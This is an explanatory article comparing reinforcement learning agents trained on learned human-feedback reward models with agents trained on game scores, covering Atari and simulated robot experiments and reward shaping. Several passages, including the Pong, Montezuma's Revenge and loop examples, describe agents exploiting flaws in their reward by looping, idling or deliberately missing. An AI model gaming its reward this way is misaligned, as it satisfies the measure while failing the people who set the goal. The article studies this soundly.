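# How human feedback changes agent values and behaviour compared with environment reward

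## Two sources of reward and how to compare the agents they produce

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more of it. Often a designer writes a fixed program that computes the reward from events in the task, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot has covered. This is called environment reward. With human feedback, by contrast, people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict their judgements and supplies the reward in their place. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) credit human feedback with a decisive role in making large language models serve human objectives.

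Human feedback and environment reward do not always produce the same agent, even on the same task. Finding the cause of a difference takes care, because switching sources changes several things at once.

### Agents, policies and returns

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains the basic terms with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is the current screen image or the last few images. It then picks an action from a fixed set of joystick moves. The game engine advances and returns a reward, which is the points just gained. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

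Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Atari experiments commonly set it at 0.99, so a point that arrives 100 steps from now (about seven seconds of play) counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of an immediate point. At 0.995 it would count for 61%. The task score is the total environment reward in one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Researchers use it to grade an agent whatever reward they trained it on.

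### The two training loops

With environment reward, the policy acts, the designer's program computes the reward, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. The program supplies a reward at every step without further human effort.

Human feedback needs a longer loop. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the version that most later work follows, and tried it on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. Three processes run side by side:

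1. The policy acts in the task. A network called the reward model assigns a predicted reward to each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the total.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
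3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, and its updated predictions go back into the first process.

The reward model is needed because a deep reinforcement learning agent may require thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch in full. In these experiments, people took three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did. What the agent learned about the rest depended on how the reward model generalised. People kept labelling throughout training because a better policy reaches situations that an untrained one never does.

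In this set-up, people judge only a second or two of play at a time. The contractors were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got there, including how many lives it had left. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept the same format in nine games but started the agents off with recordings of an expert player. Its fullest schedule used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps.

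### From choices to a reward

To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on much the same principle. Let R(A) be the reward model's predictions summed over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

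Suppose the sums are 3 and 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, the model predicts that a person would choose A with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88.

Fitting the network means choosing its weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the choice that the person actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

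Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if they chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B, so the surprising answer changes the weights much more. That would be a problem if the surprising answer were a mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better choice is. The prediction of 0.88 becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or 0.84, and the loss from a single wrong answer can't exceed about 3.

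The formula assumes that people add up the value of what they see in each clip and choose the clip with the higher total, with some noise. Researchers have proposed other accounts of how people judge, and a reward model fitted under the wrong account will derive the wrong rewards from people's choices.

### What comparisons leave open

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the sums for both 25-step clips by 125 and leaves the probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the model's output to a mean of zero and scaled it to a constant spread.

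Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but if the agent can end an episode, the constant may matter more than anything else in the reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a very simple case. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. If the reward is +1 per step, the best policy is to stay as long as possible, but if it is −1, the best policy is to leave at once. The two versions differ only by 2 per step, a difference that comparing equally long clips cannot detect.

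The added constant cancels because researchers compare clips of the same length. It would not cancel if they compared a 25-step clip with a 10-step one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited comparisons between clips of any length would determine the reward of every event that can happen in the environment, provided the noise in those comparisons exactly follows the Bradley–Terry model.

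Comparisons also lose fine detail because a label records which clip was better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. In principle, noise in people's answers reveals the size of the gap. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, the gap in reward is about 2, and if they prefer it 55% of the time, the gap is about 0.2. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfectly consistent ones. But their proof requires the exact frequency of each answer, which means many answers to the same pair, and real projects have a few thousand labels spread over pairs that people mostly see once.

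The loss showed up in the game *Q\*bert*, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them. Over a clip of 25 steps, the reward model that Ibarz and colleagues fitted to human choices did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. Over 1,000 steps its totals matched the score well, so the missing detail did little harm there. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to recover such detail by training reward models on the strength of a preference as well as its direction. It treats a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference, though the response times in its control-task experiments were simulated.

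### Isolating the human contribution

An agent trained on human feedback differs from one trained on the game score in two ways. Its reward comes from a network fitted to a small number of comparisons, and a person rather than a program judges its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues separated these two differences by training a third agent on synthetic labels. For this agent, a program looks up the true reward of the two clips in each comparison and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The reward model and training loop are the same as for the agent trained on human feedback. They then scored all three agents on the true reward.

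The gap between the agent trained on true reward and the one trained on synthetic labels measures how much worse an agent does when it has to learn the reward from comparisons. Comparing the synthetic-label agent with one trained on human labels then shows the effect of the person, which can be positive or negative.

Other factors affect both measurements. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the agent on true reward gets feedback at every step while the other gets it on under 1% of its experience, so the first gap reflects the amount of feedback as well as its form. For the second gap, Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs for the synthetic curves but had a single run for each human one, and their contractors labelled at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels in particular stretches of training. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors were also told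 to judge first by whether the robot stood upright and to use speed to the right only as a tie-breaker, so their labels partly reflect the judgement of the researcher who wrote the instructions.

Synthetic labels have since become a standard tool because they are free and repeatable. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), for instance, tests its method on preferences computed from a handcrafted reward. Some papers still compare synthetic labels directly with human ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human teachers across seven sets of simulated robot data. Two datasets for a walking robot account for the entire net drop (one fell from 108.1 to 90.8). On each of the other five, the scores for the two kinds of teacher were within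 four points of each other.

The design needs a task with a score that everyone accepts as the truth, but the purpose of human feedback is to train agents on tasks that have no such score. Better statistics will not remove this limit.

### Four reasons for a gap

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible reasons why an agent trained on feedback falls short. The source of the reward determines which of them can apply.

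| Source of the training reward | What can lower the task score |
|---|---|
| Environment reward | Poor optimisation |
| Reward model fitted to synthetic labels | Poor optimisation; poor fit of the reward model |
| Reward model fitted to human labels | Poor optimisation; poor fit; labelling mistakes; a person who wants something other than the score |

The reward model's fit is the easiest to check. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward for the same stretches of play. A perfect model would put every point on a straight line, and with synthetic labels most games came reasonably close. If the reward model tracks the score but the agent still earns little learned reward and a low score, the optimisation is at fault.

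Labelling mistakes are harder to see directly, so the team corrupted synthetic labels at known rates and measured the effect on the agents. Their human labellers had mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate did little damage in most games but badly hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are so rare that most pairs teach the model nothing and it depends on the few informative labels.

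In the same game, the labellers wanted the character to stay alive, but the game's score neither rewards survival nor penalises death. They marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent trained on their labels became passive. It failed when graded by the score, but the score does not measure what the labellers had asked for.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates disagreement and error separately. Each scripted user weighs three features of a robot's behaviour differently, which represents disagreement about the goal, and the software then alters 16% or 28% of the labels to represent error. Kaufmann and colleagues review evidence that real people's answers shift with fatigue, question order and wording, and that people often form a preference only while answering. They also cite a 2020 project on text summaries in which researchers agreed with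 one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Without a true score to check against, nobody can tell which of the remaining disagreements were mistakes and which were differences of opinion.

### Cues that give the reward away

A test of learning from human feedback means little if the agent can learn the goal from another source. The obvious one is the on-screen score, which a reward model could learn to read. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven games, along with the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*, a driving game.

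Episode endings can also leak information about the goal, though less obviously. Many tasks stop when the agent fails, as when a robot falls over, or when it succeeds. The documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of research, warns that this reduces two of the most common practice tasks to learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the episode ends if the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches the agent to keep it up. Any negative reward teaches an agent to drive a car up a hill quickly if the episode ends at the top. The same page cites a result in which GAIL, a method for imitating experts, reached a third of expert performance without any expert demonstrations.

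*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows how the sign of the reward affects behaviour in navigation tasks. Agents whose imitation reward was always positive ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. Agents whose reward was always negative did well when reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, these agents finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose reward could be positive or negative.

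Christiano and colleagues therefore hid the endings. Their agents experienced each game as one continuous episode, with a penalty in place of most endings, and had to learn that penalty like any other part of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues used the same arrangement in *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface for air, and found that their agents never learned to surface. Hiding the endings had made it more rewarding to stay down and shoot, because the reward gained that way was larger than the small penalty at the end of a game.

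### What "values" can mean for such agents

Two agents that earn the same task score may still have different values. "Values" here means only how an agent ranks outcomes, as shown by its choices across situations, including ones it never met in training. The definition does not cover feelings or experience. *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, does not deduct points for deaths, so one agent could reach a given score while dying constantly and another could reach it without dying at all. Anyone watching them play would see this difference at once, though their scores would be identical.

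Identical behaviour in the training environment does not show that two agents were trained on the same reward either. Skalse and colleagues prove that different reward functions can share exactly the same best policies in a given environment. For example, an action might lead to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chance, while a safe alternative always gives a reward of 1.5. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for X and 0 for Y. The action is worth 1 on average under both, so an agent trained on either takes the safe option every time. If the environment changes so that X comes up nine times in ten, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward but 1.8 under the second. Agents trained afresh in the new environment will then take the safe option under the first reward and the action under the second.

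The general result covers any reward that can depend on where an action leads. If the data fix only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, as demonstrations of behaviour do, then the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Comparisons constrain it more, since a person who sees two outcomes side by side can say which is preferable. But they give no information about events that could not happen during training, and the reward model's output for those events depends on how the network happens to generalise.

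Tests in changed environments can therefore measure two different things. If training continues in the new environment, the test mostly measures the reward model. If the policy runs there unchanged, the reward model is not used, and the test measures which features of its observations the policy came to rely on. A policy network holds no copy of the reward it was trained on, and it may respond to something that merely accompanied reward during training.

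The remaining option is to inspect the networks. This is fairly easy for a reward model, because a researcher can feed it chosen clips and read the rewards it predicts, as Ibarz and colleagues did for their plots. A policy is harder to inspect because it outputs actions, not valuations. A researcher can search for an internal signal that tracks some feature, such as the position of a goal, but finding one shows only that the network represents the feature. To show that the agent's choices depend on the signal, the researcher has to alter it and check that the behaviour changes.

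## What agents trained each way learn to do

An agent that learns its reward from comparisons can score nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, and occasionally scores higher. On harder tasks it usually scores lower, sometimes by a wide margin. Much of the direct evidence comes from two projects, from 2017 and 2018, that trained agents both ways on the same tasks.

### Simulated robots and seven Atari games

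Christiano and colleagues began with eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping, reaching for a target and balancing a pole. For each task, one agent learned from 700 human comparisons. Others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and a baseline agent received the true reward at every step.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks, but their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than the baseline. The team suggested that the reward model may be easier to learn from because it assigns higher rewards to whatever usually comes before a high reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on Ant, where they were more useful because the labellers were told to favour an upright robot.

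The rewards in these tasks are easy to learn because each is a simple function of distances, positions and velocities, and the reward model received such quantities directly. The team also removed the usual penalty for large torques, since a person watching a clip cannot see torque. In the Atari games, the reward model had to work from screen images.

Results varied by game. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for agents to match or nearly match those trained on the true reward. In *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, agents trained on synthetic labels learned more slowly but eventually performed close to agents trained on the true reward. They never caught up in *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*, though they learned to play both and often cleared the first level of *Space Invaders*.

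Each human-trained Atari agent learned from 5,500 comparisons. On most games, these agents scored about the same as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly less, and often about the same as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The worst result was in *Q\*bert*, where the human-trained agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect this was because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In *Enduro*, the human-trained agent beat the baseline because the labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars.

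Agents trained on comparisons also learned skills for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800. In *Enduro*, an agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching, so there are no scores to compare with those of other agents.

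### Demonstrations and the number of labels

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and added three in which an agent rarely finds a reward by chance: *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. They compared agents that learned only from comparisons with agents that also had recordings of an expert player, three to nine episodes per game. Agents with recordings first learned to copy the expert, then trained on the learned reward while the algorithm kept the recordings in memory and continued to favour the expert's actions in them. They ran each set-up with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, which were nearly always synthetic.

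The recordings made the largest difference in the games that require exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, and in *Hero* extra labels helped only agents that also had recordings. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with recordings and the smallest set of labels outscored one with the full 6,800 labels and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

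People can compare only what the agent does. If it moves more or less at random and never reaches anything valuable, every clip looks equally pointless and the labels carry little information. A recording takes the agent to places where its behaviour is worth judging.

Agents that only copied the expert did poorly in most games, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to improve on copying in seven of the nine. In *Private Eye*, comparisons seriously damaged performance unless the software added its own labels ranking clips of the expert above clips of the agent's play from just after it had learned to copy the expert. The expert was mediocre at *Enduro*, and agents that started from the expert's recordings of that game ended up with lower scores than agents that had never seen them.

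More labels did not reliably raise scores. Without recordings, doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the *Breakout* score from 40 to 100 but lowered the *Q\*bert* score from 7,800 to 5,800 and the *BeamRider* score from 4,000 to 3,000. The choice of learning algorithm could matter more than the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues had used A3C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, while Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. In *Enduro*, A3C with comparisons scored 0 and DQN scored 1,600. In *BeamRider*, A3C scored 10,000 and DQN 3,000. The human-trained *Enduro* agent of 2017 had therefore beaten a baseline whose algorithm could barely learn the game, and its score was comparable to DQN's on the true reward.

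Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person can provide 750 labels an hour, so the full set of labels would take about nine hours. Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

### What it costs to learn the reward

Ibarz and colleagues also compared their agents with published scores for agents trained on the game's own reward using DQfD, the version of DQN that learns from recordings. Both kinds of agent had the same recordings. The last column gives the expert's average score in those recordings.

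| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Expert player |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| *Breakout* | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| *Enduro* | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| *Hero* | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| *Pong* | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| *Private Eye* | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| *Q\*bert* | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| *Seaquest* | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

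The learned-reward column uses synthetic labels, so the table shows the performance lost by learning a reward from comparisons, not the effect of human judgement.

The effect of replacing the true reward with the learned one varied widely between games. The learned reward led to higher scores in *Pong* and *Private Eye* and lower scores in the other seven games. Scores with the learned reward were 79% of those with the true reward in *BeamRider*, 27% in *Breakout* and 4% in *Seaquest*. The *Seaquest* result overstates the problem, because the hidden episode endings had kept these agents from learning to surface.

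The two kinds of agent also had very different amounts of feedback, since 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues expect that DQfD would do very badly if it saw the reward on only 1% of steps, though they report no scores for this. A reward model therefore learns a lot from each label. But the table shows that where a trustworthy score already exists, replacing it with a few thousand comparisons would lose most of the performance in *Breakout*, *Hero* and *Seaquest*.

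### Why scores fall

A few thousand labels are not many for a network that has to learn both what the images show and what is valuable in them. When rewards are rare, most of those labels are nearly useless. If one clip in a hundred contains a reward, only about 2% of random pairs include such a clip, so only about 135 of 6,800 labels are informative. The synthetic labeller marks nearly all the others as ties. *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* both had a high proportion of ties.

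The labels also leave out the size of a reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rescuing divers in *Seaquest* earned 100 points and shooting a fish earned 10. A comparison between one rescue and one shot shows only that the rescue is better. To learn that a rescue is worth more than five shots, the reward model needs a pair in which a rescue is preferred to five shots, and a clip of less than two seconds may be too short to show five. If the model gives the rescue 20 points and each shot 10, and a rescue takes as long as three shots, the agent will keep shooting. Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons failed to convey how much larger the game's reward is for collecting all the divers and surfacing with them than for shooting enemies.

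Knowing the size of a reward does not always help. Christiano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward instead of learning from comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. The team had limited every Atari reward to the range from −1 to 1, so the exact totals contained little information about reward size.

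A reward model can also miss a great deal without harming the agent. Points in *Enduro* accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so the synthetic labeller often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a one-point difference in score. The reward model could not predict these choices, and its loss remained more than four times the lowest possible value. But it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and agents trained on it played well.

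Clip length affects how much the reward model learns from the time a person spends comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that, the time they took to judge a clip grew roughly in line with its length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. On the robot tasks, using single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same result.

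### How agents outplay the people who judge them

An agent that only imitates an expert cannot do much better than the expert, but an agent trained on human feedback can outperform its labellers, because judging play is often easier than playing. A labeller who drives badly can still see that passing a car is better than being passed. The learning algorithm then searches for steering that produces more of what the labeller liked, and the agent practises for far more hours than the labeller ever will.

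Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman play in *Pong* and *Enduro*, meaning that the agents did better than the expert who made the recordings. That expert played both games poorly. In *Pong* the expert never won and lost by eight points on average. In *Enduro* the expert's best score was 803, compared with 1,200 for the agent in the table. The table's scores come from agents trained with synthetic labels, but the *Enduro* agents beat the expert under every condition, including human labelling.

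A more direct test comes from *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which recorded how well each trainer could play. Nine people each played two games of Atari *Bowling*, then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. Each then trained a new agent for 15 minutes by signalling, as it played, how good or bad its behaviour was. A session produced about 1,000 signals.

The method is simpler than the training loop for comparisons. A neural network learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards. Because people react late, the software applies each signal to everything the agent did between about 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The long window helped because trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell. Before the session, the network had already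 learned to compress screen images into 100 numbers, so it did not have to learn this from the trainer's signals.

After seven minutes of human feedback, the agents' average score in *Bowling* had passed their trainers' average, and after 15 minutes it had passed that of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainer. Double DQN and A3C, two standard algorithms of the time that trained on the game score, learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. They still did not play well after 50 to 100 million training steps, probably because the game gives points so rarely.

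*Bowling* suits the method unusually well because the player makes only a few decisions per throw and the result is visible within seconds. It was also the only game Warnell and colleagues tried. The advantage depends on people recognising good play, and Christiano and colleagues think their *Q\*bert* labellers had trouble doing so.

### Single runs

The weakest part of the early evidence is the comparison between human and synthetic labels. Each human-label curve from Christiano and colleagues shows a single run. Ibarz and colleagues also ran each human condition only once, but ran each synthetic condition three times. When they plotted learned reward against true reward, they used the most successful synthetic run and the only human run, which biases the comparison in favour of synthetic labels.

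Two runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce very different results. In *Breakout*, the score depends heavily on whether the agent discovers that it can tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. A poor run with human labels could therefore be due to poor labels or to the agent never finding the tunnel. A single run also samples only one group of labellers. The uneven learning curve for one robot in 2017 was caused by one contractor who did not keep to the usual labelling schedule.

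The results for individual games are therefore weak evidence, including the *Q\*bert* failure and the 2018 finding that human labels beat synthetic ones in *BeamRider*. When Ibarz and colleagues returned to *Q\*bert* with recordings of an expert, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones. Overall, human labels usually did about as well as synthetic labels or somewhat worse, and only occasionally better. This pattern is more trustworthy because it appears across many tasks in both projects. Repeating the human runs would not have been very expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

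### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with true reward for other kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They trained agents on each kind in ten environments, such as walking robots and highway driving, with five runs per condition. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as an expert trained on the true reward. In others, such as the robot tasks Swimmer and Ant, the agents did significantly worse.

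Christiano and colleagues had come close to the true reward on versions of both those tasks with 700 labels, while Metz and colleagues used 10,000 clips. One likely reason for the difference is that Metz's team fitted each reward model in advance and then left it fixed, whereas Christiano's team kept collecting labels as the agent improved. The learning algorithms also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

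Descriptions, rather than comparisons, generally gave the highest scores in these simulations. A description assigns a value to a whole group of similar situations. A program can compute that value easily, but a person might find it hard to provide. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also found comparisons fairly weak on their own. Its scores are averages of ten runs, scaled so that random play gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. An agent that learned its reward from 32 simulated expert demonstrations of landing a spacecraft scored 115.7. A reward model that combined comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops scored between 93.5 and 100 on all six tasks.

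The combined model had more feedback in total, so Baur and colleagues repeated the test with the total amount of feedback held fixed. Combinations still matched or beat the best single kind of feedback on the three tasks that involve controlling a moving system, but on small grid mazes, using only one informative kind was often better.

Both projects found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better agent. In the experiments by Metz and colleagues, the learned rewards for Ant correlated strongly with the true reward, yet the agents performed poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the correlation was low and the agents came close to expert level. In one of the grid mazes, Baur and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true one, ignoring differences in scale and zero point. The closest, at 0.380, trained an agent that scored 82.3. The combined model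 was almost as close, at 0.383, and its agent scored 100. To train a good policy, a reward must rank the available actions correctly, and some errors can spoil that ranking while barely changing the overall fit.

All these scores come from simulated feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) instead used recordings of 50 real people who had each rated an agent continuously for five or ten minutes per task. The tasks were *Bowling*, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The software turned the ratings into comparisons between moments at most a few seconds apart and fitted one reward model per person. The 50 models then voted on which clips were better, and the agent continued training on a reward model fitted to the votes.

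In the treasure hunt and in hide-and-seek, agents trained this way outscored agents trained with an expert-designed reward that gave guidance at every step, based on distances and the area explored. *Bowling* had no such reward for comparison. Individual reward models were less dependable. With all 50 people included, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt than an older method that predicts the ratings directly. The agents also received the environment's own reward for finishing the task while people were rating them, so Ji and Chen's results show what human feedback adds to a sparse reward, not what it achieves alone. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar design, with one policy trained on the task reward and another on that reward plus a learned human reward.

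Methods that work well with synthetic labels do not always work well with human ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that chooses which pairs to ask about. With crowd-sourced human labels, the method did much worse on two tasks than asking about random pairs, possibly because the labellers disagreed with one another. Wrong labels can also reduce performance more than they did in most of the Atari games. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on certain datasets as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 20%, while the paper's own method remained stable.

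A label that contradicts the score may reflect a real preference rather than an error. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed each clip's true total score above the video so that volunteers could use it when two clips looked equally good. In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. An agent that learns from such choices may move the way people prefer but score lower.

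## Feedback that rewards progress as well as results

People who judge an agent usually give it some credit for getting closer to a goal, often without being told to. Researchers call it reward shaping when an agent gets reward for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. A designer can also write shaping into an environment reward. Shaping can make a hard task learnable, but it can also lead an agent to keep repeating the rewarded steps and never finish the task.

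### Where credit for progress helps

In Christiano and colleagues' *Enduro* experiment, human labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. An untrained agent steers at random and rarely passes one, so it could learn little from the score or from synthetic labels based on the score. The human labels let the reward model rank two failed attempts, so the agent could start improving before it had passed any cars.

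In the Ant task, the environment reward included a hand-written bonus for keeping the robot upright, but the labellers' preference for an upright robot proved more useful. The labellers used speed only to break ties, so a fallen robot should have lost every comparison with a standing one, however fast it was moving. If both robots were upright, one that moved would beat one that stood still.

Ibarz and colleagues suspect that implicit shaping also explains why human labels beat synthetic ones in *BeamRider*.

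Shaping probably did no harm in *Enduro* and Ant because the agent could not keep getting credit for progress without also achieving the result. In *Enduro*, for example, a car that keeps gaining on the one ahead eventually passes it.

### When the step displaces the goal

In *Pong* and *Breakout*, a player has to hit the ball to score, and the labellers cared more about hits than about points. After a miss, the first hit on the new ball is easy, so under the reward model fitted to these labels, it was sometimes worth missing the ball to get that easy hit. In both games, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on synthetic labels. In *Pong*, very few synthetic labels were enough to solve the game, while agents trained on human labels still improved significantly with more labels.

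Labellers who disliked deaths in *Montezuma's Revenge* were also shaping the reward, since staying alive helps an agent collect points. But the game has many ways to die and few points to find, so penalising death mostly teaches an agent what to avoid. Their feedback produced a passive agent because standing still is a safe way to avoid dying.

Ibarz and colleagues thought that human labels might work better than synthetic ones in games that require exploration, because a person can reward an agent for heading somewhere promising before it has scored. Their labellers did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but these labels created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

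The design of the reward model suggests how a pit can form. The model takes the last four screen images as input and outputs a reward for being in that situation. If labellers like clips in which the character heads for a ladder, the model assigns a high reward to situations near the ladder, and the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by staying there. The agent has never gone beyond the ladder, so nobody has labelled clips from that area and the model has no basis for predicting a high reward there. The labeller wanted the agent to pass the ladder, but the learned reward favours staying near it.

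Recordings of an expert gave more consistent guidance because they show the whole route, including what comes after each step. Ibarz and colleagues note that MacGlashan and colleagues had also argued, in 2017, that people are bad at shaping rewards.

### A loop that pays more than the goal

A small example shows how credit for progress can outweigh the goal. An agent stands five steps from a goal. Each step closer pays 1 and each step back pays 0. Reaching the goal pays a further 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. With discount factor γ, the agent that walks straight to the goal earns

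$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + 11\gamma^4$$

An agent that steps forward and back until time runs out earns 1 on every other step:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots + \gamma^{98}$$

| Plan | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 15 | 14.5 | 10.7 |
| Step forward and back | 50 | 31.9 | 5.3 |

Without discounting, the loop earns more than three times as much reward as walking to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, it still earns more than twice as much. At 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away add almost nothing to the total, and walking to the goal earns more. The two plans earn the same amount at about 0.96.

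Without discounting, an agent that could observe the time step would earn even more. It would step forward and back for 94 steps, then walk to the goal, for a total reward of 62. Because it would reach the goal every time, checking only whether it got there would not reveal the back-and-forth stepping.

The agent can collect reward by looping because it gains 1 for each step forward and loses nothing for each step back. If it lost 1 for each step back, the loop's undiscounted total would be 0, while the straight walk would still total 15.

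### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. It might be high near the goal and low far away. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

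on top of the original reward. The theorem says that adding F never changes which policy is best, whatever potential the designer picks.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over T steps, discounting each one as usual. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the first term before it. The same happens at every later step, which leaves

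$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

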